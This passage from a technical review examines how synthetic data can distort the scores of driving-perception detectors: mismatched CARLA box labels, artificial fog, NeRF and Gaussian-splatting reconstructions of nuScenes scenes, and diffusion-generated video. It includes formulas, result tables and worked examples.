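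Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, measured the effect in CARLA. They first replaced CARLA's own boxes, some of which had the wrong size, with corrected ones. Then they imitated the annotators by shrinking each box towards the visible points. For each dimension of the box,

reduction = a + b × d

where d is the difference between the size of the box and the extent of the points inside it. For length, a is 0.2 m and b is 0.25. For width they are 0.05 m and 0.25, and for height 0.05 m and 0.05.

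Suppose a car is 4.5 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the points on it extend over 3.3, 1.5 and 1.3 m. The length shrinks by 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.5 m, the width by 0.15 m and the height by 0.06 m. The new box measures 4.0 × 1.75 × 1.44 m and has 79% of the original volume. A detector that has learned to draw the smaller box therefore reaches an IoU of at most 0.79 with the original label, even if it makes no mistake. KITTI requires 0.7, which leaves little room for actual errors.

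The table gives AP on cars of moderate difficulty for a lidar detector trained on KITTI and tested on CARLA scans with both kinds of box.

| Test data | 3D boxes | Boxes seen from above | 2D boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, original boxes | 43.9 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| CARLA, same scans, shrunken boxes | 68.3 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| CARLA, shrunken boxes, better sensor model | 76.1 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Real KITTI | 82.9 | 91.2 | 94.7 |

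The first two rows use identical point clouds, so the 24-point rise in 3D AP comes entirely from the labels and accounts for more than half of the 39-point difference between the original CARLA score and the real one. The better sensor model raised 3D AP by another eight points. It imitates the two optical centres of KITTI's lidar and so places more lidar points on distant cars. With the shrunken boxes, letting the laser pass through car windows raised 3D AP from 62.7 to 68.3. The remaining seven points of the difference are harder to explain, because the CARLA streets are not copies of the KITTI streets.

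A detector trained on CARLA scored 93.2 with the original boxes and 89.5 with the shrunken ones, so the original boxes were not inherently harder to predict. They were probably easier because the size of an original box does not depend on how much of the car is visible. The KITTI detector did badly because its training boxes followed a different rule from the test boxes.

Shrinking the boxes could also hide detector faults that the test should expose. Marcus and colleagues chose the constants by trial, and they acknowledge that a loose box can come either from the labelling rule or from a car that really is larger. For example, if a detector trained on small European cars underestimates the length of American pickups, shrinking the labels could make its predictions look correct.

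*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes digital twins of two road junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles, that differed from the real data in several ways. Their boxes were tighter than the real annotations, and they had no walking pedestrians. Their scans contained about 220,000 points each, while the real test scans had been cut to 50,000. The Hannover twin was also displaced relative to the real sensor's coordinates, which would shift every box by the same amount. The study trained detectors on the twins, but the same differences would apply in reverse to a detector trained on real data and tested on the twins.

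The datasets' classes also have to be matched. Ljungqvist and colleagues reduced BDD's 10 classes and GTA V's 32 to five shared classes. They counted vans as cars, trailers as trucks, and bicycles and motorcycles as one class. Without this step, a detector that correctly locates a van but labels it a car would get a false positive and a miss.

### Objects no annotator would have marked

A game engine can label an object that covers two pixels or sits behind tinted glass. Ljungqvist and colleagues found GTA V labels on people inside vehicles and on objects that were sometimes too far away to see. The game also labels the bonnet of the player's own car. The researchers removed the bonnet and all boxes smaller than 100 pixels in area. However, a box of 10 × 10 pixels still passes that limit, and it is only about two pixels wide after the image is shrunk for YOLOv3.

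Suppose a rendered test set contains 100 labelled people, 20 of them barely visible inside cars. A detector that finds 64 of the other 80 and none of the 20 has a recall of 0.80 on the people an annotator would have marked, but 0.64 on the full set. A detector trained on the game may learn to report a person in every driver's seat, which could account for part of the difference between 0.89 and 0.44 on GTA V.

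The usual remedy is to keep labels only for objects that are visible enough. Gaidon and colleagues calculated how much of each virtual car was hidden or outside the frame, and set the limits separately for each video so that the remaining labels resembled KITTI's as closely as possible. Other datasets use a virtual lidar. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a CARLA dataset with artificial fog, labels a vehicle only if it is within 100 m and returns at least five lidar points.

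Rules that remove labels with too few lidar points can also remove vehicles that are visible to a camera. Panwar and colleagues compared their labels with CARLA's own record of which pixels show vehicles. The boxes covered at least 99% of the vehicles within about 40 m but only 87.8% overall, and most of the missing ones were distant vehicles with too few lidar points. If a camera-based detector finds one of these, the detection counts as a false positive.

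### Crowded and empty streets

The number of objects in a scene affects precision even when the detector behaves the same way. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the objects and produces 0.2 false positives per image. With one object per image, it averages 0.8 true positives and 0.2 false positives, a precision of 0.80. With ten objects per image, the average number of true positives rises to 8 while false positives stay at 0.2, so precision rises to 0.98.

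Real and rendered datasets do differ this much in the number of objects per image. Nowruzi and colleagues counted an average of 6.09 cars per image in BDD and 1.45 in the GTA V data, after removing objects less than 4% as high as the image. The detector in the example would have a precision of 0.96 on cars in BDD and 0.85 in GTA V. Rendered images can, however, contain more people than real ones. Synscapes has 11 people per image, whereas a mixture of KITTI and Cityscapes images has about one, and this difference would inflate a detector's precision on Synscapes.

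In practice, crowded scenes probably also cause more false positives, which would reduce the effect. Testers can avoid much of the problem by reporting recall and false positives per image instead of precision alone, by choosing rendered scenes with as many objects as the real scenes, or by correcting statistically for the difference in object count.

The mix of near and distant objects also differs. Nowruzi and colleagues found that 67% of the cars in BDD covered less than 1% of the image, compared with 50% in CARLA. CARLA's lower share of small cars would help a detector that struggles with distant ones.

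### Artificial fog, rain and night

Changing only the weather avoids many of these problems, because the objects and their labels stay the same. Gaidon and colleagues re-rendered each of their five clones in other conditions and measured how far MOTA fell.

| Condition | DP-MCF | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Clone in original conditions | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Overcast | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Sunset | 75.4 | 79.7 |
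| Rain | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| Fog | 37.0 | 28.6 |

Fog lowered scores by far the most, almost entirely by reducing recall. MDP tracked better than DP-MCF in clear weather but much worse in fog.

The size of each drop in score depends on how the software renders the weather. Virtual KITTI's rain was a simple effect that did not model how raindrops bend light. When *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) repeated the comparison with newer graphics, changes in lighting had less effect on DP-MCF's results. At least part of that difference must have come from the new images and the detector's response to them, because the tracking method had not become better at handling sunsets.

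Artificial fog has a firmer physical basis. The standard formula mixes the colour of each pixel with the colour of the fog:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the clear pixel, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains. A car 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast when visibility is 50 m, and 64% when visibility is 165 m. The formula needs the distance to the object at each pixel, which a simulator can supply exactly but which must be estimated for edited recordings.

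*FogDrive* applies this formula to 666 scenes from CARLA, giving each scene one clear version and three with different fog densities. Panwar and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv8 on clear scenes and tested it on all four versions of other scenes. They also trained a separate detector for each fog density.

| Test images | Visibility | mAP, trained on clear images | Recall, trained on clear images | mAP, trained on the same fog |
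|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 0.692 | 0.623 | – |
| Light fog | 165 m | 0.561 | 0.558 | 0.693 |
| Moderate fog | 100 m | 0.459 | 0.440 | 0.716 |
| Dense fog | 50 m | 0.272 | 0.253 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 61% of its mAP in dense fog. Some of that loss comes from counting vehicles hidden by the fog as misses, because the labels include vehicles up to 100 m away, twice the visibility distance. But the detector trained on dense fog reached an mAP of 0.647 with the same images and labels, so the images contained enough information to avoid most of the first detector's loss.

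In moderate fog, the fog-trained detector scored higher than the clear-weather result. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog hides distracting background while leaving the labelled vehicles detectable. Real fog could have the same effect, but uniform artificial fog may be easier to learn than real fog, which drifts and thins out.

Pixel-level similarity poorly predicts how a detector will respond to such images. Panwar and colleagues tried to remove the fog before detection, and used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for closer matches, to compare the result with the clear original. In light fog, a neural network trained for the task reached 26.4 decibels, and a simple method from 2009 reached 13.0. The detector still scored slightly higher on the simple method's output (0.627 versus 0.609).

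A fog simulation can test only the effects that its designers include. *FogDrive* leaves radar signals unchanged because fog hardly weakens radar at the wavelength used in cars. This assumption is reasonable, but it means the dataset cannot show whether a radar performs poorly in fog. Its detectors learned to recognise vehicles from CARLA scenes, after initial training on everyday photographs, so the scores do not show how much accuracy a detector trained on real roads would lose. Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

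Such a check is difficult because real fog comes with different light and traffic, and usually without a clear image of the same scene. ACDC, a set of about 4,000 real images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, includes matching clear-weather images. A tester could add artificial fog to the clear images, run one detector on the clear, artificial-fog and real-fog images, and compare how much its score drops in each kind of fog. If the detector lost 15 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog of similar density, the artificial test would be too lenient. Testing several detectors would also show whether they rank in the same order in both kinds of fog.

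## Can a module be tested on re-rendered recordings of real drives?

People built the Virtual KITTI clones by hand in a game engine, whereas a computer reconstructs a scene by fitting a 3D model to the recording. The model can then produce an image from the exact position of the real camera. A tester can run a detector on both the real image and the rendered copy and compare the results object by object.

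### From a recording to a 3D model

The computer starts with a rough model of the street, renders it from the position of a recorded image, and measures how far the result differs from that image. It adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times with different images. In Gaussian splatting, it adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of each translucent blob. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), it adjusts the weights of the network. Both methods find a pixel's colour C by following a line of sight from the camera and blending whatever it meets:

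C = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th blob or point on the line. A half-transparent grey blob in front of an opaque red one gives a pixel that is half grey and half red.

Many driving methods, like *UniSim*, model each vehicle separately, because moving cars would otherwise leave smears.

A model can reproduce the images it was fitted to better than any others. For a fair test, researchers hold back some frames, fit the model to the rest, and render the held-back frames from their recorded positions. These on-log views are still fairly easy to render, because the model was fitted to frames recorded just before and after each one.

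### Three detectors on 111 scenes

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test of this kind. They used the 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain from the 150 scenes in the nuScenes validation set, because no rendering method for driving could yet reproduce lens flare or water spray. They reconstructed these scenes with NeuRAD, a NeRF method for driving data, and ran three camera-only detectors, all trained on real nuScenes images, on both the real frames and the renderings.

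| Detector | mAP, real images | mAP, renderings | Relative loss | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |

These losses are far larger than the median difference of 1.6% that Fong and colleagues found between detectors' validation and test scores on nuScenes. They also differ between detectors. PETR and BEVFormer tie on real images, but BEVFormer leads by almost nine points on the renderings. A developer comparing their mAP on reconstructed scenes would reject PETR for a weakness that appears only in simulation.

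Most of the loss comes from missed and spurious boxes. NDS, half of which is mAP, fell by 11.0 points for FCOS3D, 11.5 for PETR and 5.8 for BEVFormer. The fall in mAP accounts for at least 80% of each drop. The boxes the detectors placed correctly were nearly as accurate as before.

Lindström and colleagues also tested MapTRv2, a network that draws lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. Its mAP fell from 64.5 to 54.0, a loss of 16%, which is smaller than for any of the detectors. That is plausible, because NeuRAD often renders the fixed parts of a scene more accurately than the moving ones. (The standard nuScenes split has training and validation drives on the same streets, which inflates both scores. With separate streets, MapTRv2 scored 26.6 on real images and 23.2 on renderings.)

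### Whether the detector finds the same objects

The last column of the table compares the detector's two outputs with each other. Lindström and colleagues treat the boxes from the real image as the ground truth and compute the NDS of the boxes from the rendering, matching boxes whose centres lie within 2 m of each other. Then they swap the roles and average the two results:

detection agreement = ½ × [NDS(rendered boxes against real boxes) + NDS(real boxes against rendered boxes)]

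For *UniSim*, Yang and colleagues had made the comparison in only one direction.

Agreement reveals changes that cancel out in an average. In the earlier example of 100 pedestrians, the detector found 80 in each set of images, but only 70 in both. If the detections on the real images are treated as ground truth, the detector has ten false positives and ten misses on the synthetic images, so its precision and recall are both 87.5%.

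One fine-tuned version of MapTRv2 scored nearly the same on real images (25.2) and renderings (24.3), but the agreement between its two sets of outputs was only 73.9. A useful baseline would be the agreement between its outputs on two real photographs taken a moment apart, because a detector's output varies a little even then.

*Instance Performance Difference* (2024) gives another reason not to judge similarity by mAP. If the synthetic images cover a broader range than the real ones, mAP can rise even though the two sets differ. Comparing the same object in both images avoids this problem and shows where the differences lie. For all three detectors in the nuScenes test, agreement fell as the evaluation included objects farther away, which cover fewer pixels.

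### Teaching the detector to tolerate renderings

The usual response to such a gap is to improve the renderer. Lindström and colleagues instead trained the detectors a little further, a step known as fine-tuning, on images that look like renderings. They tried three kinds:

- real images with added noise, blur, colour changes and loss of resolution
- NeuRAD renderings of 110 training scenes, mixed in with the real images
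- real images that a second network had altered to contain NeuRAD's typical faults

The third method takes less work to extend than the second because it needs no new reconstruction for each scene. All three methods keep the original labels. The table gives mAP on real images, then on renderings.

| Fine-tuned on | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 32.2 / 13.5 | 38.6 / 20.2 | 38.4 / 29.1 |
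| Noise, blur and colour changes | 32.5 / 13.5 | 34.0 / 20.4 | 38.9 / 31.0 |
| NeuRAD renderings | 31.2 / 23.5 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 38.5 / 31.7 |
| Images altered by a network | 32.5 / 24.5 | 31.4 / 26.1 | 37.5 / 33.0 |

Fine-tuning on either renderings or altered images helped a great deal. FCOS3D gained ten or eleven points on renderings and lost at most one on real images. PETR's mAP on real images fell by 7.2 points, almost a fifth of its score, after fine-tuning on altered images. This is a clear exception to the paper's conclusion that real performance suffers little or not at all. Part of the loss may come from the extra training itself, since the PETR version in the first row had a learning rate 2,000 times lower than the others and its weights hardly changed.

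A more basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the module under test. The simulation tests the right module only if the developers put the fine-tuned detector in the car and accept any loss of accuracy on real data. If they keep the original in the car, the fine-tuned detector's successes in simulation are weak evidence about the original. Fine-tuning can also change how detectors rank. On real images, the original PETR led FCOS3D by more than six points, but after fine-tuning on altered images it trailed by one, while on renderings it still led.

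Fine-tuning on one renderer's faults may also not help with another's. A detector that has learned to recognise NeuRAD's blurred pedestrians could still miss pedestrians whose outlines break up into loose blobs, as can happen with Gaussian splatting.

### AETHER and its trust radius

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, used Gaussian splatting and corrected the rendered images instead of the detectors. Their simulator, also called AETHER, renders camera images and lidar scans from the same 3D model. A network called the restorer then cleans up the camera images. They trained it on renderings from unfinished reconstructions, each paired with the real photograph of the same view, and excluded the training scenes from all tests.

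They measured detection in two end-to-end driving systems, UniAD and VAD, which both produce object boxes as an intermediate step in planning. They rendered 17 nuScenes scenes from the recorded path and from positions up to 3 m to the side. Their mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1, covers only vehicles and pedestrians and includes hidden ones, so it is not comparable with official nuScenes scores.

| Images | UniAD mAP | Share of on-log score | Share of real score | VAD mAP | Share of on-log score | Share of real score |
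|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | – | 100% | 0.202 | – | 100% |
| Rendered, on-log | 0.265 | 100% | 70% | 0.170 | 100% | 84% |
| Rendered, 1 m off | 0.272 | 103% | 72% | 0.171 | 101% | 85% |
| Rendered, 2 m off | 0.255 | 96% | 67% | 0.163 | 96% | 81% |
| Rendered, 3 m off | 0.242 | 91% | 64% | 0.149 | 88% | 74% |

UniAD loses 30% of its mAP when renderings from the same camera position replace the real images. Moving the camera 3 m to the side reduces the remaining mAP by only another 9%.

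The researchers use the second kind of loss to decide how far the simulated car may stray before its camera images become unreliable. For each sideways offset δ they compute

retention(δ) = AP at offset δ / AP on the recorded path

The trust radius is the largest offset up to which retention stays at 90% or more. It is 2 m for VAD and 3 m for UniAD. The UniAD figure is based on a separate set of simulated drives in which retention never fell below 94%. AETHER marks each step of a simulated drive as trusted if the car is within this radius and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded route.

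Retention compares one rendering with another, so it doesn't measure the first and larger loss, between the real recording and its on-log rendering. At a 3 m offset, UniAD keeps 91% of its on-log score but only 64% of its score on the real recording. VAD has a smaller trust radius than UniAD but keeps more of its real score at every offset.

A poor renderer can pass the same test. Li and colleagues also rendered the scenes with NeuroNCAP, an older simulator, on which UniAD scored 0.125 on the recorded path and 0.113 at 2 m. UniAD therefore retained 90% of its score, enough for a trust radius of 2 m, even though its mAP on these images was two thirds lower than on real ones. The researchers state that the trusted mark does not certify fidelity to the real world. They report the on-log loss separately, and it should be quoted alongside the radius.

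The drop in score on the recorded path also depends on which scenes are used. On another set of 20 scenes, UniAD scored 0.415 on real images and 0.221 on AETHER's renderings, which is 53% of its real-image score, compared with 70% on the earlier scenes. VAD's score on the renderings was 70% of its real-image score, compared with 84% earlier.

The radius covers only sideways movement and only detection. The researchers chose the 10-degree heading limit without a similar calibration, and most untrusted steps in their simulated drives exceeded that limit. When they started UniAD 3 m off the recorded path, its driving score halved, although it detected objects almost as well as on the path. Other outputs, such as its map of the road, may have degraded more, or the starting position may have been harder to drive from.

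### Do image-quality scores predict the gap?

Running every detector on every rendering is slow, so researchers would like an image score that shows whether a rendering is good enough. *Cam2Sim* (2026) distinguishes two groups of such scores. The first group compares each rendering with the real image from the same position. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) does this pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

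MAX is the highest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. A higher PSNR is better. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained on photographs and measures how much its internal responses differ, so a lower score is better.

The second group compares whole sets of images and needs no matching pairs. For the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. The formula, as *Learning-based 3D Reconstruction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives it, compares the features' means μ and covariances Σ in the real set (r) and the synthetic set (g):

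FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Identical image sets have an FID of 0. In *Cam2Sim*, replacing plain CARLA images of a recorded drive with Gaussian splatting renders cut the FID from 245.9 to 37.7.

Lindström and colleagues calculated these scores for each of their scenes and compared them with BEVFormer's detection agreement. All the scores correlated with agreement, LPIPS and FID most strongly. They therefore suggest using FID off the recorded path, where the paired scores are unavailable.

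Li and colleagues' results make FID look less dependable. They rendered the recorded views of the same 17 scenes with seven methods, listed here from lowest to highest FID.

| Method | FID | LPIPS | PSNR (dB) | UniAD mAP | VAD mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AETHER | 16.9 | 0.232 | 24.4 | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| HUGSIM | 37.4 | 0.319 | 24.2 | 0.241 | 0.111 |
| NeuroNCAP | 40.4 | 0.401 | 21.6 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
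| StreetGS | 42.2 | 0.340 | 24.3 | 0.253 | 0.107 |
| OmniRe | 47.2 | 0.356 | 23.2 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| PVG | 56.8 | 0.430 | 24.4 | 0.232 | 0.064 |
| UniSim (re-implemented) | 136.4 | 0.526 | 18.1 | 0.107 | 0.043 |

NeuroNCAP and StreetGS have almost the same FID, but UniAD detects objects about twice as well on StreetGS images. NeuroNCAP renders its images with NeuRAD, the same method for which FID had worked well.

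The two studies varied different things. Lindström and colleagues compared scenes rendered by one method, so the faults were all of the same kind, and scenes with more of them had both worse FID and worse detections. Different methods produce different faults, and the faults that worsen FID most may not be the ones that worsen detections most.

Pedestrians are one such case. NeuRAD treats all moving road users as rigid, so it renders walking people badly. UniAD's AP for pedestrians was 0.012 on the NeuroNCAP images and 0.136 on the StreetGS images, which accounts for almost half of the difference in mAP. The fault barely affects scores for the whole image because a pedestrian covers so little of it. If a 1600 × 900 rendering has a PSNR of 26.4 dB, blurring a pedestrian of 4,000 pixels enough to raise the squared error there by 2,500 per pixel lowers the PSNR by only 0.2 dB. It therefore helps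 to score objects separately, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) does with 5,834 image crops of objects in road works.

UniAD also did worse on vehicles (0.238 against 0.371), so blurred pedestrians cannot explain the rest of the difference. Small displacements may be a cause. *Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018) reports that FID barely changes when images are slightly distorted, whereas LPIPS rises steadily. A 3D detector can be sensitive to such shifts. If a camera is 1.5 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a car 40 m away meets the road 45 pixels below the horizon. If the rendering places that point two pixels higher, the car appears to be 41.9 m away. For a detector that relied on this cue, the error would exceed two of the four nuScenes distance limits, although the image would look just as realistic. NeuroNCAP's lower PSNR and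 higher LPIPS are consistent with displaced or distorted objects, but they do not prove it.

LPIPS agrees with VAD's mAP more closely than FID does, ranking the seven methods in the same order except that NeuroNCAP and PVG are swapped. AETHER's LPIPS needs some caution, however, because the researchers trained the restorer partly to minimise LPIPS.

The effect of better images also depends on the module. The OmniRe row of the table shows AETHER without its restorer. With the restorer, FID fell from 47.2 to 16.9 and VAD's mAP rose from 0.107 to 0.170, but UniAD's mAP stayed practically the same, so no one could have predicted both results from a single image score.

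Even the name of the rendering method does not reliably predict how much accuracy a detector will lose. BEVFormer lost 24% of its mAP on NeuRAD images in the first study, whereas UniAD, whose detector builds on BEVFormer, lost 67% in the second. The studies used different scenes and scoring rules, and image quality also differed, with a PSNR of 26.5 dB in the first and 21.6 dB in the second. Li and colleagues trained NeuRAD themselves with its default settings, so their figures may not represent it at its best. Once a renderer has been checked with the detector in question, FID and LPIPS can help a tester find its worst scenes, but they are weak grounds for choosing between renderers or skipping that check.

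### Away from the recorded path

A simulated car soon leaves the path of the recorded one, for instance by changing lane or swerving round a pedestrian. The tester can still calculate where every labelled box lies relative to the new camera position, and so can compute mAP. But the tester has no real photograph from that position to pair with the rendering.

Lindström and colleagues moved the camera 1 and 2 m to either side in 14 scenes where this would not put it inside another car or a wall. They tested the detectors that had been fine-tuned on altered images. BEVFormer's mAP fell from 32.3 on the recorded path to 29.6 at 1 m and 26.9 at 2 m. Its agreement with the real detections, after allowing for the shift, fell from 77.4 to 59.5. The ranking of the three detectors did not change.

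Such a fall has at least two causes that are hard to separate. The rendering gets worse as the camera moves away from the viewpoints of the images used to build the model. The new view may also be harder or less familiar. From 2 m to the left, a parked van may hide a pedestrian who was visible before, and a real camera there would not have captured the pedestrian either.

Tests of MapTRv2 showed that an unfamiliar camera view can cause large errors. When the researchers shifted the camera so that the car straddled the edge of the road, the network drew the edge beside the car, where it almost always is in training data. When they turned the cameras 90 degrees to the side, mAP fell from 24.6 to 5.2 on streets that the network had not seen in training. After they added rotated renderings to the training data, mAP reached 17.3 on the same test images. Since the images had not changed, much of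 the original loss came from the network's lack of training on such views. Some of the gain could still come from learning the faults of rotated renderings, and the researchers stress that they cannot separate the two effects.

FID has the same problem off the recorded path. It compares renderings from the new position with real images from the old one, so it may rise simply because the two views show different things. In the rotation test, FID rose from 54 to 127 at 90 degrees and then fell to 113 at 180 degrees, although the researchers saw no obvious decline in image quality as the angle increased.

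Several groups have tried to obtain the missing reference images. *XLD* (2024) does so in simulation, where a virtual camera can record the same street from 1 to 4 m off the path. For *Para-Lane* (2025), Ni, Du and colleagues drove a sensor vehicle along three parallel lanes of real roads, one after another. They explain that a single vehicle would need a rigid frame several metres wide to record neighbouring lanes at once. With basic Gaussian splatting, PSNR was 23.0 dB for held-back images from the same lane and 17.1 dB for the next lane. Using images from the lanes on both sides raised the next-lane figure to 18.7 dB. Methods they tested on both datasets generally did better on *XLD* than on the real roads, so simulated references may make off-log rendering look easier than it is.

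Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, collected repeated drives through the same places from existing datasets. For viewpoint shifts of about a lane, the average PSNR of nine methods fell from 20.7 to 15.6 dB. Because decibels are logarithmic, this means the mean squared error more than tripled, although they describe it as a drop of about 25%.

In both studies of real roads, the traffic changed between drives, so the researchers masked out cars and pedestrians in their main comparisons. The results therefore show how well the methods render roads and buildings from a new position, but not whether a detector would still find a pedestrian there.

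Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues (2026) solved this in *MV2* by filming the same traffic at the same time from a car, a scooter in another lane and a drone. Only 50 of the 200 recorded sequences passed their checks on camera positions. With PVG, the best method they tested, PSNR was 27.0 dB for held-back images from the car's central camera, 25.4 dB for a second camera on the same car, and 20.2 dB for the scooter's view. The trend was the same for moving objects.

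With recordings like these, a tester could separate the effect of the viewpoint from the effect of the rendering by running one detector on the real view from the car, the real view from the scooter, and a rendering of the scooter's view made from the car's images alone. A drop in accuracy between the two real views would come from the viewpoint, and a further drop on the rendered view would come from the rendering. Dharavath and colleagues compared only image quality, but their masks of moving objects could serve as rough labels for a 2D detector.

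## Does a detector's score on generated video test the detector or the generator?

A tester can compare an on-log rendering of a reconstructed scene with a real photograph, but generated video starts only from a layout. Most current generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into images in many small steps, guided by the boxes, road map and text in that layout. The generator may not follow the layout exactly, so a detector's score on such video depends on both the generator and the detector.

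### The standard protocol

Researchers usually run a detector on generated video in order to evaluate the generator. *MagicDrive-V2* (2024) describes a typical procedure, which uses nuScenes:

1. The tester takes the layouts of the 150 validation scenes, including the 3D boxes, the road map, the recording car's path and a text about the weather and time of day.
2. A generator trained on the 700 training scenes produces video for all six cameras from each layout.
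3. The tester keeps the first 16 frames and runs a detector on them, usually BEVFormer, which has learned from real nuScenes images.
4. The tester treats the boxes from the layout as the ground truth and computes mAP.

BEVFormer can also draw a road map, which the tester compares with the input map using mIoU. The paper uses both scores to measure "controllability", meaning how closely the video follows the layout. Its procedure comes from a 2024 workshop contest for generators. According to *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025), the winner's mAP was 107% higher than that of MagicDrive, the organisers' baseline generator. *DiVE* (2025) uses the contest's evaluation to compare a newer generator with others.

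### One detector, five generators

*WorldSplat* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists one pretrained BEVFormer's scores on video from five generators. The last row of the table gives a reference for real images.

| Source of the images | mAP | Map mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| MagicDrive3D | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| DiVE | 24.6 | 36.0 |
| WorldSplat | 29.3 | 38.5 |
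| Real nuScenes images | 36.6 | 40.6 |

The detector and the requested boxes are the same for all five generators, so the rise from 11.9 to 29.3 comes from the generators. A developer using each new generator to monitor BEVFormer would have seen BEVFormer's measured accuracy grow by a factor of 2.5 with no change to the detector.

The real-image scores come from the *WorldLens* benchmark of Liang and colleagues. Their detector also has a BEVFormer encoder and gets almost the same scores on MagicDrive's video (11.8 and 18.3), so the two detectors are probably very similar. BEVFormer's mAP on MagicDrive's video is about a third of its mAP on real images, and its mAP on WorldSplat's video is 80% of it.

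Part of the remaining loss comes from low image resolution rather than from how well a generator draws. *MagicDrive* (2023) reports that reducing real images to 224 × 400 pixels lowered a detector's mAP from 35.5 to 23.5. MagicDrive's own images, which are about as small, scored 12.3. Low resolution therefore explains about half of the difference in mAP between MagicDrive's images and full-size real ones.

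The generator's training also affects the score. In one experiment, *MagicDrive-V2* trained versions of the same generator for the same amount of computing time. The version trained only on short, small clips scored 10.2, and the version trained on a mix that included longer and larger clips scored 15.4.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same generator. *Seeing Beyond Views* (2024) reports an mAP of 2.4 for video from MagicDrive's published weights, a fifth of the figure in the table. The detector used in that paper scored a normal 35.5 on real images, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers produced or prepared the video.

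### What a low score can hide

When a detector fails to find a pedestrian that the layout asked for, there are at least four possible reasons:

- The generator did not draw the pedestrian.
- The generator drew the pedestrian in the wrong place or at the wrong size.
- The pedestrian is in the right place but looks unlike those in the detector's training images.
- The pedestrian looks realistic, and the detector failed anyway.

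Only the last of these clearly counts against the detector. An unfamiliar style might expose a real weakness, or it might be a style that no camera would produce. When Lindström and colleagues fine-tuned FCOS3D, it regained about half of the mAP it had lost on renderings of reconstructed scenes, so those unfamiliar-looking images contained enough information for it to find many more of the objects than it had before fine-tuning.

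Objects that the generator omits limit the detector's score. If the generator leaves out 10 of 100 requested pedestrians, even a perfect detector can find only the other 90, so its recall is at most 0.9. Lowering the confidence threshold doesn't help, because the missing pedestrians aren't in the image.

A misplaced object can lower the score twice. Suppose the layout asks for a car 30 m away and the generator draws it 10% too small. The car then looks about 33 m away, and a camera-based detector that judges distance by size will put its box there. This error of about 3 m exceeds three of the four nuScenes distance limits. At each of those three limits, the box counts as a false positive and the requested car counts as a miss, although the detector has described the image correctly.

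Detector errors and generator errors can therefore produce the same recall. In one test, the generator draws all 100 pedestrians well and the detector misses 40. In another, the generator leaves out 25 of the 100 and misplaces 15, and the detector finds every pedestrian in the images. Recall is 0.6 in both tests. Precision may differ, since the 15 misplaced pedestrians produce false positives in the second test, but it would be the same if the detector reported 15 nonexistent pedestrians in the first.

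Annotators could separate some of these causes by labelling a sample of the generated images without seeing the requested boxes. If they found 90 of 100 requested pedestrians and the detector found 60 of those 90, its recall on the pedestrians present would be 60/90 = 0.67. This corrects for pedestrians the generator left out, but it does not show whether the detector missed the other 30 because of their style.

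### Six generators and four kinds of module

*WorldLens* extends the protocol to several modules. Liang and colleagues took video from six generators and ran three modules on it, all trained on real data: a network that detects objects and draws road maps, a tracker, and the occupancy network SparseOcc. They scored tracking with AMOTA, which averages tracking accuracy over different levels of recall, and occupancy with RayIoU.

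| Source of the video | mAP | NDS | Map mIoU | AMOTA | RayIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 11.8 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| DreamForge | 16.4 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 19.6 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 13.3 | 26.8 |
| OpenDWM | 9.4 | 22.0 | 27.6 | 6.9 | 24.8 |
| DiST-4D | 22.4 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| X-Scene | 15.6 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 8.8 | 23.7 |
| Real video | 36.6 | 44.7 | 40.6 | 36.3 | 37.1 |

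(The paper prints OpenDWM's mAP as 0.944 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other errors and the NDS formula give 0.0944, so this is a misprint.)

Even visually appealing generated video can reportedly lower detection or segmentation accuracy by 30 to 50%. That range fits NDS, which falls by 26 to 51% from its real-video value, but the losses vary widely across other measures: 39 to 74% for mAP, 13 to 55% for map mIoU, 58 to 81% for tracking and 28 to 38% for occupancy. Tracking probably suffers most because a tracker has to recognise the same object from frame to frame, so flicker affects it as well as missing objects.

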